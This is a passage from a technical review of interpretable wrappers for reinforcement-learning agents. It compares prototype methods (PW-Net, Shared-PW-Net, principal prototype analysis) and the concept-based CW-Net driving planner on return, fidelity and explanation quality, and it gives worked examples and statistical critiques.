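For each control in the racing game, Borzillo and colleagues collect the states in which the agent used that control more strongly than its average, cluster them with k-means, and use the first centres on the resulting list as the initial prototypes. Training then adjusts the prototypes freely for ten passes. After that, the program replaces each prototype every second pass with the representation of the nearest recorded state, so that each prototype again has a corresponding picture.

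In the racing game, starting from clusters rather than at random helped most with small and large pools. With four prototypes and two slots per action, the average return was 211 from random starts and 219 from clusters. With eight prototypes and three slots, it was 214 and 219. With six prototypes, both starts gave about 219. In Pong, clustering gave the higher average in only two of the four configurations that Borzillo and colleagues compared.

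The finished wrapper matches PW-Net's return without anyone choosing examples, although it copies the original agent's actions less closely. Its explanations are harder to read than PW-Net's, as the assignment that Borzillo and colleagues show for six prototypes and three slots illustrates:

| Action | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | *p*6 | *p*4 | *p*5 |
| Accelerating | *p*3 | *p*1 | *p*6 |
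| Braking | *p*4 | *p*2 | *p*5 |

They interpret *p*6 as a left turn in the steering row, and *p*4 and *p*5 as right turns. In the accelerating row, they list *p*6 among the examples of a road that is straight or has no pronounced curves. The same frame has two descriptions, depending on which action it is meant to explain, because nobody decided in advance what it should show and observers interpret it afterwards.

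Sharing a prototype between actions also links those actions, which PW-Net's separate projections and hand-set weights are meant to prevent. Resemblance to *p*4 contributes to both steering and braking, so a car that turns right because of *p*4 will also tend to brake, unless other terms in the braking sum cancel this out.

### Choosing examples by geometry

Vamshi and Yang (2026) attribute the weakness of PW-Net* to learning the prototypes and the task at the same time. Their method, principal prototype analysis, chooses the prototypes before training the wrapper.

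The first stage requires every recorded state to have a class. In Pong, the class is the chosen move. For continuous controls, Vamshi and Yang label each state with the control that has the largest absolute value. They apply a sigmoid (an increasing function that maps numbers into a fixed range) to the absolute values before comparing them, but this doesn't change which is largest. If the car steers left at 0.4 with gas at 0.6 and no brake, the state is labelled "accelerate".

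A network with a single layer of weights then maps each embedding of roughly 100 numbers to a list of 50. Its training combines two losses from metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart.

**The proxy-anchor loss** groups states by action. A proxy is a learned list of numbers that represents a class. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning*, define the loss with the cosine similarity *s*(*x*, *p*) between an item *x* and a proxy *p*:

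*L* = mean over *p* of log(1 + Σ exp(−*α*(*s*(*x*, *p*) − *δ*))) + mean over *p* of log(1 + Σ exp(*α*(*s*(*x*, *p*) + *δ*)))

The first sum covers the items in the proxy's own class and falls as they become more similar to the proxy. The second covers all other items and falls as they become less similar. The first mean includes only proxies whose class appears in the current batch. The margin *δ* sets how similar or dissimilar the items should be, and the scale *α* concentrates training on the worst cases. With *α* = 10 and *δ* = 0.1, for example, an own-class item with similarity 0.2 is pulled toward the proxy over a thousand times as strongly as one with similarity 0.9.

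Vamshi and Yang replace the cosine similarity with Euclidean distance. Distance is small for items that are alike, whereas similarity is large, so the signs in the exponents should be reversed. The formula printed in the paper keeps the original signs, so it rewards the network for moving states away from their own proxy and towards the others, the opposite of what the text describes.

**The manifold loss** preserves the shape of the data. It assumes that embeddings lie near a curved surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the embedding space. For instance, successive embeddings might trace a curve as the racing car rounds a bend. *Piecewise-Linear Manifolds for Deep Metric Learning* (Bhatnagar and Ahuja, 2024) approximates the manifold with small flat patches, and Vamshi and Yang use the same construction.

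The program builds a patch around a state from its nearest neighbours. It tries adding further neighbours one at a time, refits a flat three-dimensional patch each time with principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most), and keeps the newcomer only if the patch still reproduces all its points to a quality of at least 90%. For another state, it then measures two distances: *o*, how far the state lies off the patch, and *p*, how far along the patch its projection lies. The similarity is

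*s*′ = 1 / (1 + *o*²)^*N*α × 1 / (1 + *p*)^*N*β

The program calculates this from both states' patches and averages the two values to get *s*. The loss sums (*δ*(1 − *s*) − *D*)² over all pairs of states, where *D* is the distance between the two states in the small network's output and *δ*, set to 2 here, is the largest target distance.

*N*α is larger than *N*β, so similarity falls faster off the patch than along it. For example, suppose *N*α = 4 and *N*β = 0.5, values Vamshi and Yang use in their tests, and two states are each 0.5 from a third. Ordinary distance would treat them as equally close to it. But if one lies along the patch, its similarity to the third state is 0.82, and the loss pushes the distance between them towards 0.37. If the other lies directly off the patch, its similarity is 0.41 and the target distance is 1.18. These figures assume the calculation gives the same value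 from both sides.

The two losses can conflict. Consecutive frames in which the car changes from accelerating to braking probably lie on the same patch, so the manifold loss pulls them together while the proxy-anchor loss pushes them apart. Vamshi and Yang simply add the losses. Each proxy has a copy that follows it slowly, and after 200 passes through the data the program picks the recorded state nearest to each slow copy as the prototype for that class.

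In the second stage, these states replace the hand-picked examples, and PW-Net trains as usual. The first stage takes about two hours with parallel computing and contributes only the choice of four frames to the finished racing wrapper. PW-Net learns its own projections, so a state that the small network placed near the "brake" frame may not be near it in the wrapper's projections. The return was about the same as with hand-picked prototypes in the racing game, and about the same as with the stand-in prototypes in *Humanoid Standup*. The *Humanoid Standup* result therefore gives no evidence that the elaborate geometry chooses better examples than a simple rule.

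### What automatic selection leaves out

Labelling states by absolute value discards the direction of the action. In *Humanoid Standup*, the 17 controls become 17 classes, so a joint twisting hard one way gets the same label as the same joint twisting hard the other way. The proxy-anchor loss then pulls these opposite actions towards a single proxy. Vamshi and Yang avoid this in the racing game by giving left and right their own components, which produces the same four categories that people had chosen for PW-Net. In that game the program picks the frames, but a person still defined the categories.

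This is awkward for PW-Net because its similarity scores are never negative, so a control with a single prototype and a fixed weight can push in only one direction. To push both ways, it needs a second prototype, a contribution from another control's prototype, or some other adjustment to the output. Vamshi and Yang do not explain which of these their *Humanoid Standup* wrapper uses, so a reader cannot tell what its 17 examples mean for the direction of each joint.

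The label also ignores all controls but the strongest. Standing up probably requires several joints at once, and a prototype for one joint may come from a frame in which four others were working almost as hard. ProtoSAC, which learns its prototypes from the start, doesn't need such labels because each prototype has its own distribution over continuous actions.

By default, principal prototype analysis produces one prototype per class, which brings back the problem with class means. *Robust Calibrate Proxy Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2023) points out that a single proxy forces a whole class to gather around it, and that learned proxies drift away from the real samples. Mapping a proxy to the nearest real state provides an image to show but does not make the class less varied. *ProtoX*, which explains agents through example states, takes this variety into account by grouping states by scenario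 as well as appearance, because an agent may take the same action in situations that look quite different.

More prototypes per class might help, but the evidence is mixed. When Vamshi and Yang added prototypes in *Bipedal Walker*, where a simulated robot learns to walk, the return rose and then levelled off. In *Pong* it rose and then fell. They suggest that *Pong*'s encoder adds noise when processing pixels and that this noise builds up with each extra prototype, but they did not test this separately. Borzillo and colleagues found no clear decline in *Pong* between six and ten prototypes, although their prototypes were shared and learned differently. Each added prototype also gives a person another picture to study, and using two per direction for every joint in *Humanoid Standup* would require 68.

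The hardest part of choosing examples automatically is finding ones that are meaningful to people. The geometric method favours states that the encoder represents as central to their class and easy to separate from other classes. The agent did brake in a frame labelled "brake", but the label doesn't identify what in the frame led it to do so. If the encoder separates braking frames mainly by the speed indicator, the chosen frame may show an unremarkable stretch of road. Participants in Vamshi and Yang's study slightly preferred the hand-picked racing frames for every manoeuvre except accelerating.

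There is also an argument for machine-chosen examples. Kenny and colleagues describe PW-Net's agent as "forced to use human-friendly prototypes", which means its categories come from people and may not be the ones the original agent relied on. An example drawn from the encoder's own groupings could reveal a distinction nobody thought to look for, such as two kinds of braking that people would treat as one. But someone would have to look at the frames and work out what they have in common.

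## Wrappers that reason through named concepts

CW-Net explains decisions through named concepts, whereas a stored frame leaves the viewer to work out what it shares with the present scene. The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features and then compute the answer from them.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks in which a function *g* scores the input *x* on concepts that people chose beforehand, and a function *f* computes the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). One network grades knee X-rays for arthritis through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another recognises 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both need concept labels during training but not afterwards. On the X-rays, the best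 of these networks had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best one misidentified 19.9% of photos, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. A doctor who notices that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that score, and the network recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true values, fixing two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

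Training these networks also adjusts the layers that read the image, so they are not wrappers. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) adapted them to finished networks by keeping those layers, the encoder, frozen. For each concept, they pass 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, through the encoder and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of embeddings. The direction *v* perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. A new image with embedding *z* gets the score ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ / ‖*v*‖², which rises as the embedding moves in that direction. A weighted sum of the scores gives the class, and a penalty during training keeps the weights small and many of them at zero. With eight concepts, the method almost matched a skin-lesion classifier, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, a set of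 everyday images in 100 classes, it reached only 52.0% accuracy with 170 concepts, against the original network's 70.1%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues close most of that gap by adding a second path from the embedding straight to the answer, which makes up for what the concepts miss and raises CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%. However, part of the decision now bypasses the concepts, so the network no longer meets the third condition for a wrapper. They found that the extra path intervened only when the concepts gave a wrong answer, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which the network keeps its performance but becomes less faithful. According to *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), networks with a bypass cope well with an incomplete list of concepts when people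 correct the concept scores on familiar inputs, but underperform when the inputs are out-of-distribution.

CW-Net has no bypass, so its concept scores have to carry everything the car needs to choose where to drive.

### The planner inside the car

The planner that CW-Net wraps takes as input a description *s* of the scene, which a separate perception module produces from sensor data. The description covers the car, the other road users, the map and the route. Kenny and colleagues describe the planner's work in five steps.

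1. A scene encoder *H* turns the description into an embedding *h* = *H*(*s*).
2. A trajectory generator *G* proposes 146 candidate trajectories, τ(1) to τ(146). Each one is a possible course for the car.
3. Another encoder, *E*, combines the scene with each candidate and produces one embedding per candidate, *z*(*i*) = *E*(*h*, τ(*i*)).
4. The reward layer *R* turns each embedding into a number, *r*(*i*) = *R*(*z*(*i*)), which estimates how closely the candidate resembles what a human driver would do.
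5. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

The racing agent has one embedding per moment, while this planner has 146, and the last layer ranks them.

The planner follows a design called DriveIRL, whose generator computes smooth trajectories to a set of hand-picked distances ahead, without a neural network. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later planner from the same company, reports that most of DriveIRL's candidates accelerate or brake too much for most situations. The choice of trajectory therefore depends mostly on the reward layer, which is a good reason to explain that layer. However, if every candidate is poor, CW-Net can show how the car ranked them but not why the generator failed to offer a better one.

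The reward layer learned from people by inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, here 80 hours of expert human driving, and works back to a reward that would account for it. In DriveIRL's training, as Tomov and colleagues describe it, the candidate closest to the human's actual course counts as the right answer, provided it would not hit anyone. Training raises the probability of that candidate,

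*P* = exp(*r*\*) / Σ exp(*r*(*i*)),

where *r*\* is its reward and the sum covers all the candidates. With three candidates and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

This makes the planner similar to the game-playing agents but not quite one of them. It did not learn by trying actions and collecting points, and a high reward means that a trajectory looks human, not that it is safe. This difference hardly affects the wrapping procedure, which needs only the planner's embeddings and decisions. Tomov adds that the wrapped planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, which the explanations could reveal.

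### Replacing the reward layer

CW-Net removes *R* and puts two new layers in its place:

*c*(*i*) = *C*(*z*(*i*))

*r*′(*i*) = *R*′(*c*(*i*))

The concept classifier *C* gives every candidate a list of concept scores, which the program converts into probabilities. The new reward layer *R*′ receives only that list. The car follows the candidate with the highest *r*′, and a display shows that candidate's concept scores as percentages.

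The classifier has to score each trajectory in its scene because *R*′ takes only the concept scores as input. If it scored the scene alone, all 146 candidates would have the same concept scores and therefore the same reward, and the planner could not choose among them.

An invented example with three candidates and two concepts shows what this means for the person reading the display. *R*′ is a weighted sum, with weights of +2 on "approaching stopped vehicle" and −1 on "close to another vehicle".

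| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward *r*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Slow gently | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The car stops, and the display shows 80% for the stopped vehicle and 30% for closeness. If all three candidates scored 0.80 on "approaching stopped vehicle", the rewards would be 1.00, 1.10 and 1.30. The car would still stop and the display would show the same percentages, but the difference in rewards would come entirely from closeness. A driver who took the larger percentage as the reason for stopping would be wrong. Identifying the reason also requires the scores of the rejected candidates.

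In PW-Net a person fixes the weights, so a resemblance to "right turn" always steers the car right. CW-Net learns its weights, *R*′, so a driver cannot tell from a high concept score alone whether the car is about to brake. The driver has to learn from experience that the stopped-vehicle score tends to rise before the car slows down.

### Two losses

Kenny and colleagues freeze *H*, *G* and *E* and train only *C* and *R*′. Two losses guide the training.

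The concept loss compares the scores *c*(*i*) with labels for the type of scenario. Because of this loss, a particular unit in the list comes to stand for "close to cyclist" and not for an arbitrary mixture of features. Kenny and colleagues used a focal loss, a variant that concentrates training on cases the network still gets wrong. Tomov and colleagues give its formula, which their planner also uses for ranking trajectories:

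loss = −(1 − *P*)^γ · log *P*

*P* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and γ sets the focus and is not the reward discount factor. With γ = 2, a case at *P* = 0.1 weighs about 1,800 times as much as one at *P* = 0.9, compared with about 22 times as much without the first factor.

The driving loss compares the new rewards with the original planner's choice. If the original planner chose candidate *m*, the loss is

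−log( exp(*r*′(*m*)) / Σ exp(*r*′(*i*)) ).

In the example above, the new layers give "stop" a probability of 0.58. The loss is 0.54 if the original planner also stopped and 1.24 if it slowed gently. The target is the planner's decision, not the human driver's, so CW-Net learns to copy the planner's mistakes along with its good choices, which is necessary for understanding that planner.

Both losses act on the classifier, and they can conflict. Many labels describe only the scene. For example, a car is approaching a stopped vehicle whichever of the 146 trajectories it then takes. A classifier that reproduced such labels perfectly would score every candidate the same on them. But the driving loss requires scores that differ between candidates, so it pushes the classifier to add distinctions that the labels do not contain.

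Koh and colleagues studied this conflict in their own networks by comparing three ways of training. An independent bottleneck trains *g* and *f* separately, and *f* learns from the true concept values. A sequential bottleneck trains *g* first and then trains *f* on its predictions. A joint bottleneck, like CW-Net, trains both at once on a weighted sum of the two losses, where λ sets the weight on the concepts. On the birds, joint training gave the lowest error, 19.9%, against 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent training. But when λ was too low on the X-rays, the scores stopped matching the concepts they were named after, and replacing them with the true concept values made the network's grades slightly worse. A small weight on the concepts can therefore improve performance while making the concept names misleading. This can happen less in CW-Net than in Koh and colleagues' networks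 because CW-Net's encoder is fixed, but *C* can still change during training.

### Where the concepts and labels come from

The concepts in CW-Net are types of driving scenario, including "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV), "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE), "close to cyclist" (BIKE) and one called SLOW. The labels have definitions, with CLOSE, for example, meaning within 3 metres of another vehicle.

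A numerical rule makes labelling easy, because a program can apply it to a recorded scene that already lists the vehicles' positions. But the rule is narrower than the phrase on the display. A parked car 2.9 metres to the side counts as close, but a lorry braking 4 metres ahead does not. A driver who sees "close to another vehicle" may read it as a warning about the traffic ahead, although the phrase refers to distance in any direction.

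The designer also has to decide whether concepts exclude each other. A softmax layer makes the probabilities add up to 100%, so a higher probability for one concept leaves less for the others. A sigmoid layer scores each concept separately. Kenny and colleagues allow either or both. Their example display shows ASV at 35%, CLOSE at 72% and BIKE at 12%, which add up to 119%, so the three cannot all come from one softmax. Separate scores suit driving better, since a car can be close to a cyclist and approaching a stopped van at the same time.

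The sources measure the training data in different units. The preprint reports 80 hours of human driving for the original planner. In September 2026, MIT News reported that the concepts were learned from 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts. At ten scenes per second, that would be about 3,600 hours, so either the wrapper was trained on far more driving than the planner, or the figure counts something smaller than a distinct moment, such as a scene paired with one candidate trajectory.

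Some methods avoid labelling, at least for images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concept names, such as a cat's whiskers and legs, from a public database of word relations and turned them into directions using CLIP, a network that places images and text in one shared space. On CIFAR-100, 527 concepts obtained this way reached 60.0% accuracy, better than the 170 labelled ones. CLIP was less reliable on specialist terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts concepts from what the encoder has learned, uses multimodal language models to summarise and score them, and selects a set for the bottleneck. Like the automatic choice of prototypes, this is attractive because the concepts come from distinctions the encoder makes. It would be harder to apply to CW-Net's planner, whose embeddings describe a list of road users and a trajectory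 and so give a language model no image to summarise.

### How well the classifier recognises its concepts

The 2024 preprint reports that the classifier had a mean accuracy of 54% on data not seen in training. Its mean precision (the share of its detections that are right) was 23%, and its mean recall (the share of real cases that it detects) was 77%. The mean F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.31.

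These figures describe a classifier that raises many false alarms. If they all belonged to one concept, 1,000 scenes might break down like this:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier detects it | 126 | 422 |
| Classifier does not detect it | 38 | 414 |

The classifier is right in 540 scenes. A classifier that never detected the concept would be right in 836 but useless, so precision and recall are more informative than accuracy here. The real figures are averages over concepts that differ greatly, with an F1 score of 0.82 for SLOW and about zero for BIKE.

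Part of the weakness comes from wrapping itself, because freezing the encoder rules out training it on the concepts. Koh and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could read concepts from a network that had not been trained on them. On the birds, it got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against 3.4% or fewer for the networks trained with concepts, and its F1 score was 0.77 against 0.92. They conclude that training a network on concepts from the start helps if developers know which concepts people will want.

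The BIKE score is an extreme case. Kenny and colleagues first suggest that there were too few scenes with cyclists, or that the focal loss failed to make up for their rarity. But they also found that the planner lacked appropriate input features for cyclists, even though the perception module detected them. The labels can include cyclists because they come from the recorded scene, but the embedding can't contain information about cyclists if none reached the encoder. Then more data or a better loss would not have helped, and a working BIKE score would have required changing the planner's inputs and retraining it, which would have made it a different planner.

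A near-zero BIKE score is therefore a poor result for the classifier, but it correctly indicates that the planner did not account for cyclists. A driver who sees only the score cannot tell whether the planner does not account for cyclists or the classifier fails to detect the planner's information about them.

According to MIT News, the larger dataset enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The preprint's figures, which are almost two years older, are much less favourable. In the preprint's simulations, the wrapped planner drove almost exactly as well as the original despite the low concept scores. Whether the low scores undermine the explanations is a question about faithfulness, since *R*′ acts on the scores whether or not they are correct.

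### Running the classifier beside the planner

Kenny and colleagues also built a version of the detector that runs beside the agent. The original reward layer *R* still chooses the trajectory, while *C* uses the same embeddings to control the display. The third condition for a wrapper excludes this arrangement.

The parallel version leaves the driving unchanged and removes the driving loss. The classifier is trained only to match the labels, so training doesn't push it to encode steering information under the name of a concept. Editing a score by hand shows how the two versions differ. If an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate in CW-Net, the rewards change and the car may pick another trajectory. In the parallel version, the same edit changes only the number on the display. Koh and colleagues likewise note that when a network predicts concepts as a side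 task, editing them doesn't affect its output. They add that a bypass makes the test harder to interpret, because the extra path may contain its own version of the edited concept.

| Arrangement | What chooses the action | Effect of editing one concept score |
|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | the concept scores alone | changes the rewards |
| Concepts with a bypass | the concept scores and the embedding | changes the result, but the bypass may counteract it |
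| Parallel version | the embedding, through the original last layer | none |

The choice of version affects how to read the road tests. Kenny and colleagues note that one of their three situations, in which the car stopped near parked vehicles with a high CLOSE score, used the variant instead of the main design. In that test, the score could not have caused the stop.

### Concepts and prototypes

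CW-Net names the type of scene but doesn't explain the classification, which matters most when the name is wrong. If the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road, the driver learns that the car has made a mistake, but not whether a kink in the lane or another car's position triggered it. A stored scene from PW-Net would at least give the driver something to compare with the road.

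A concept suits a driver with two seconds to look at a display, because the wording is always the same and the driver has nothing to compare. Concepts also help engineers, because a scenario type points to a group of training scenes, whereas a prototype points to a single scene that may be unusual in irrelevant ways. Kenny and colleagues expect researchers to use these groups to see which parts of the data influence the car at a given moment.

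In PW-Net, an unfamiliar state that is far from every prototype has similarity scores near zero, so a display could report that nothing matches. CW-Net with sigmoid scores can give a similar signal when all its concepts score low. If CW-Net uses a softmax instead, the probabilities must add up to 100% even in a scene unlike anything in training, so some concept always looks present.

Prototypes need far less preparation than labelled concepts. The racing wrapper uses four chosen frames and unlabelled recordings of the original agent, while CW-Net needs every training scene labelled for its concepts. Those labels let an observer look at a scene with a cyclist and see that the BIKE score is wrong. PW-Net doesn't allow this check, because a similarity score of 1.61 to a stored right turn has no correct value to compare it with.

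## Does the wrapped agent perform as well?

A wrapper replaces a layer that already worked, so the wrapped agent could perform worse than the original. Kenny and colleagues report no loss of performance for PW-Net, and MIT News reports none for CW-Net, but "no loss" can mean three different things.

The wrapped agent may match the original in average return, in the actions it takes (fidelity), or in which rare or unfamiliar situations it can handle.

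An agent can have one of these without the others. Suppose the original racing agent scores 219 in each of 30 episodes, while the wrapped agent scores 230 in 29 episodes and −100 in the last because it leaves the track at the start. Both agents average 219 per episode.

The right standard depends on the purpose. *ProtoX* only explains an agent, and its stated goal is high fidelity to that agent, regardless of how well the explainer would play. A safety driver should care most about rare situations.

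### Why equal return is plausible

The wrapper receives the same embedding as the layer it replaces, so it has all the information the old layer used. The function it has to copy is also simple, because the old layer only computed a weighted sum.

A small construction shows how close a copy can get. Call the original steering command *x*. It is a weighted sum of the embedding, so a linear projection can compute 2*x*, apart from a constant that cancels when the wrapper takes distances. Let the projections for "right turn" and "left turn" both do this and ignore everything else in the embedding. Choose a "right turn" frame in which the original steered at +1 and a "left turn" frame in which it steered at −1. The squared distances are then 4(*x* − 1)² and 4(*x* + 1)², and PW-Net's formula gives these commands:

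| Original command *x* | "Right turn" score | "Left turn" score | Wrapper's command, after tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Across the range from full left to full right, this hand-made wrapper's steering never differs from the original's by more than about 0.16. Distillation can use all the outputs of each projection and may get closer. The projections here only reproduce the old steering command, so they contain nothing about bends, which would spoil the explanation without making the driving worse.

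CW-Net's task is easier than it looks because the planner's old reward layer produced only one number per trajectory. The concept scores need only enough information to rank 146 candidate trajectories as that layer did. By contrast, the image classifier that lost so much accuracy when Yuksekgonul and colleagues rebuilt it had to distinguish 100 kinds of object.

### The measured scores

The table gives the average return of each original agent, PW-Net, and the newer wrapper that chooses its own examples. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft safely. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing the free end of a two-link arm up to a set height and loses a point for each step, so scores nearer zero are better.

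| Study and design | Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Newer wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzillo and colleagues: 15 seeds, 30 episodes each | Car Racing | 218.41 ± 3.00 | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 219.35 ± 0.41 |
| | Pong | 11.94 ± 0.16 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 13.03 ± 0.74 |
| Vamshi and Yang: 5 training runs, 30 episodes each | Car Racing | 219.56 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | 220.91 ± 0.85 |
| | Pong | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 14.96 ± 0.45 |
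| | Bipedal Walker | 312.32 ± 0.21 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.10 ± 0.17 |
| | Lunar Lander | 214.75 ± 1.08 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 218.01 ± 1.47 |
| | Acrobot | −85.54 ± 3.37 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | −83.12 ± 2.39 |
| | Humanoid Standup | 74,931 ± 838 | 74,980 ± 817 | 75,113 ± 840 |
| Kenny and colleagues: simulated driving, no seeds or spread | nuPlan benchmark | baseline | not tested | CW-Net within about 1% |

Outside Pong, the wrappers do about as well as the agents they wrap. In Car Racing, they score within 1.4 points of the original. In Humanoid Standup, the newer wrapper has a lead of 182 points, or 0.2%. The largest loss outside Pong is 4 points, or 1.3%, for PW-Net in Bipedal Walker, where it used substitute prototypes that nobody had picked by hand.

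The two studies overlap more than the table suggests because both wrapped the same two downloaded agents for Car Racing and Pong. Together they cover six game-playing agents, not eight. For these two games, Vamshi and Yang reused PW-Net's published scores but reran the unwrapped agents. Borzillo and colleagues report the same score and spread for PW-Net in Pong, 10.72 ± 0.26, so both rows probably show the same measurement.

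The spreads are also hard to interpret. Borzillo and colleagues give standard deviations over their 15 seeds. In Car Racing, the original agent's spread is 37 times PW-Net's, which is odd when the two score the same, unless the seeds controlled different things for each. Vamshi and Yang call their ± figures standard errors in one place and standard deviations in another. For Humanoid Standup, a 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1% to +2% if the figures are standard deviations and from about −3% to +3% if they are standard errors, so neither reading suggests a serious loss.

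Under the game's standard rules, a completed lap earns around 900 points, but these racing agents earn about 219. Borzillo and colleagues copied their environment settings from the original PW-Net study, and those settings may shorten the episodes or change the reward. If the agents instead cover only part of the track, equal return means only that the wrapper matches a mediocre driver. For Humanoid Standup, Vamshi and Yang list no score for a random or motionless body, so a reader cannot tell how much of the agent's 75,000 points comes from skill.

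### Pong

PW-Net scores lower than the original agent in Pong, by 1.2 points in one study and 1.35 in the other. An agent's return in Pong is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to +21. In Borzillo and colleagues' results, the gap is 10% of the original agent's return and about 15 times the standard error of the difference, so chance doesn't explain it.

Whether a difference in performance counts as a loss depends on how much difference one is willing to ignore. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets this margin before looking at the results and calls two agents equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies inside it. Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence of equivalence, since a small or noisy sample will produce that result for almost any pair of agents.

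None of the three studies reports an equivalence test, but the published figures allow a rough one. If the margin is 5% of the original agent's return, it is 10.9 points in Car Racing. The 90% interval for Shared-PW-Net's lead over the original there runs from −0.4 to 2.3 points, well inside the margin, so the two agents are equivalent. In Pong the margin is 0.6 points. PW-Net's interval runs from −1.4 to −1.1 and Shared-PW-Net's from +0.7 to +1.4, so neither is equivalent to the original. Both would pass with a margin of 5% of Pong's full score range, or 2.1 points. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can therefore get either answer.

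The newer wrappers beat the original agent in Pong, Shared-PW-Net by 1.1 points and principal prototype analysis by 2.9. Selection may explain part of Shared-PW-Net's lead. Borzillo and colleagues tried eight configurations in Pong, with average returns from 11.84 to 13.03, and used the highest in their main comparison. The mean over all eight is 12.5, only about half a point above the original's 11.94.

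### When the wrapper fails

A wrapped agent can plausibly match the original agent's return, but this isn't guaranteed. Vamshi and Yang ran every method with the same encoders, hyperparameters and random seeds. The wrappers differed mainly in where their prototypes came from, and some collapsed.

k-means prototypes scored −19.5 in Pong, which means losing nearly every point. They scored −106 in Bipedal Walker, against 312 for the original, and −423 in Lunar Lander, against 215. PW-Net\*, which learns its prototypes during training, did better but varied widely. It averaged 198 in Bipedal Walker with a spread of 52, and 131 in Lunar Lander with a spread of 90, so some training runs probably produced a decent agent and others a bad one.

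All these agents used the original agent's embedding, so the failures came from the new final stage. A good result for one set of prototypes does not mean another set will perform well. Anyone who wraps a new agent has no published score to rely on and has to test their own wrapper.

In Pong, PW-Net\* scored about the same in the two studies (8.85 and 8.64), but its Car Racing scores were very different (112 and −10). The negative score means the car lost more points for time taken and for leaving the track than it gained by driving.

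### Equal scores, different actions

Borzillo and colleagues also measured fidelity. For Car Racing they used the mean squared error between the wrapper's actions and the original agent's, and for Pong they used the share of moves on which the two agree.

| Wrapper | Car Racing return | Car Racing action error | Pong return | Pong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.93% |
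| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.08% |
| PW-Net\* | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.84% |
| PW-Net\*\* | 111.97 | 2.88 | 9.97 | 81.73% |

Shared-PW-Net matches PW-Net's return in Car Racing, but its action error is about seven times as large. If the error is an average over the three controls, the typical gap is 0.66 for Shared-PW-Net and 0.24 for PW-Net, where steering ranges from −1 to +1. Shared-PW-Net's single projection probably accounts for part of this difference, because it produces one set of distances for steering, gas and brake.

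Action error is a crude measure, though. PW-Net\*'s error of 344 corresponds to a typical gap of 18.5, far beyond any command the car can carry out, so the measure must include output that the game cannot use. In Shared-PW-Net, gas and brake pass through a function that removes negative values but sets no upper limit. If the original agent outputs a gas value of 1 and the wrapper outputs 3, the squared error is 4, but the car behaves the same because 1 is already full throttle. This could explain why PW-Net\* and PW-Net\*\* both score 112 although one has over a hundred times the error of the other.

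Agreement in Pong has the opposite weakness, because it counts every disagreement equally. The agent has six actions for a paddle that can only go up, go down or stay still, so some actions must have the same effect. A wrapper that picks a duplicate counts as wrong even though the paddle moves correctly. But a disagreement just before the ball arrives can lose the point. *ProtoX* draws attention to states that look alike but receive different actions. A wrapper is likely to make mistakes in these states, and an average over the whole game hides those mistakes.

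Agreement with the original agent doesn't predict return either. In Pong, PW-Net agrees with the original agent most often but scores 2.3 points less than Shared-PW-Net. PW-Net\*\* agrees less often than PW-Net\* but scores more. Among Borzillo and colleagues' eight Shared-PW-Net configurations, the one with the highest agreement, 88.81%, scored 12.27, while the one with the highest return had 88.08% agreement.

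### How far small errors can carry an agent

Even with 88% agreement, the wrapped agent can soon reach states that the original would not have reached, because an agent acts many times in a row and each action affects the next state. If disagreements were independent and occurred on 12% of steps, the first would come after about eight steps on average. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one would be 0.88 to the power 1,000, or about 3 in 10⁵⁶.

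Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do in the worst case. Let an episode last *T* steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let *ε* be the share of steps on which the imitator chooses differently from the original, counted on states that the original visits. Then

extra cost ≤ *T*²*ε*

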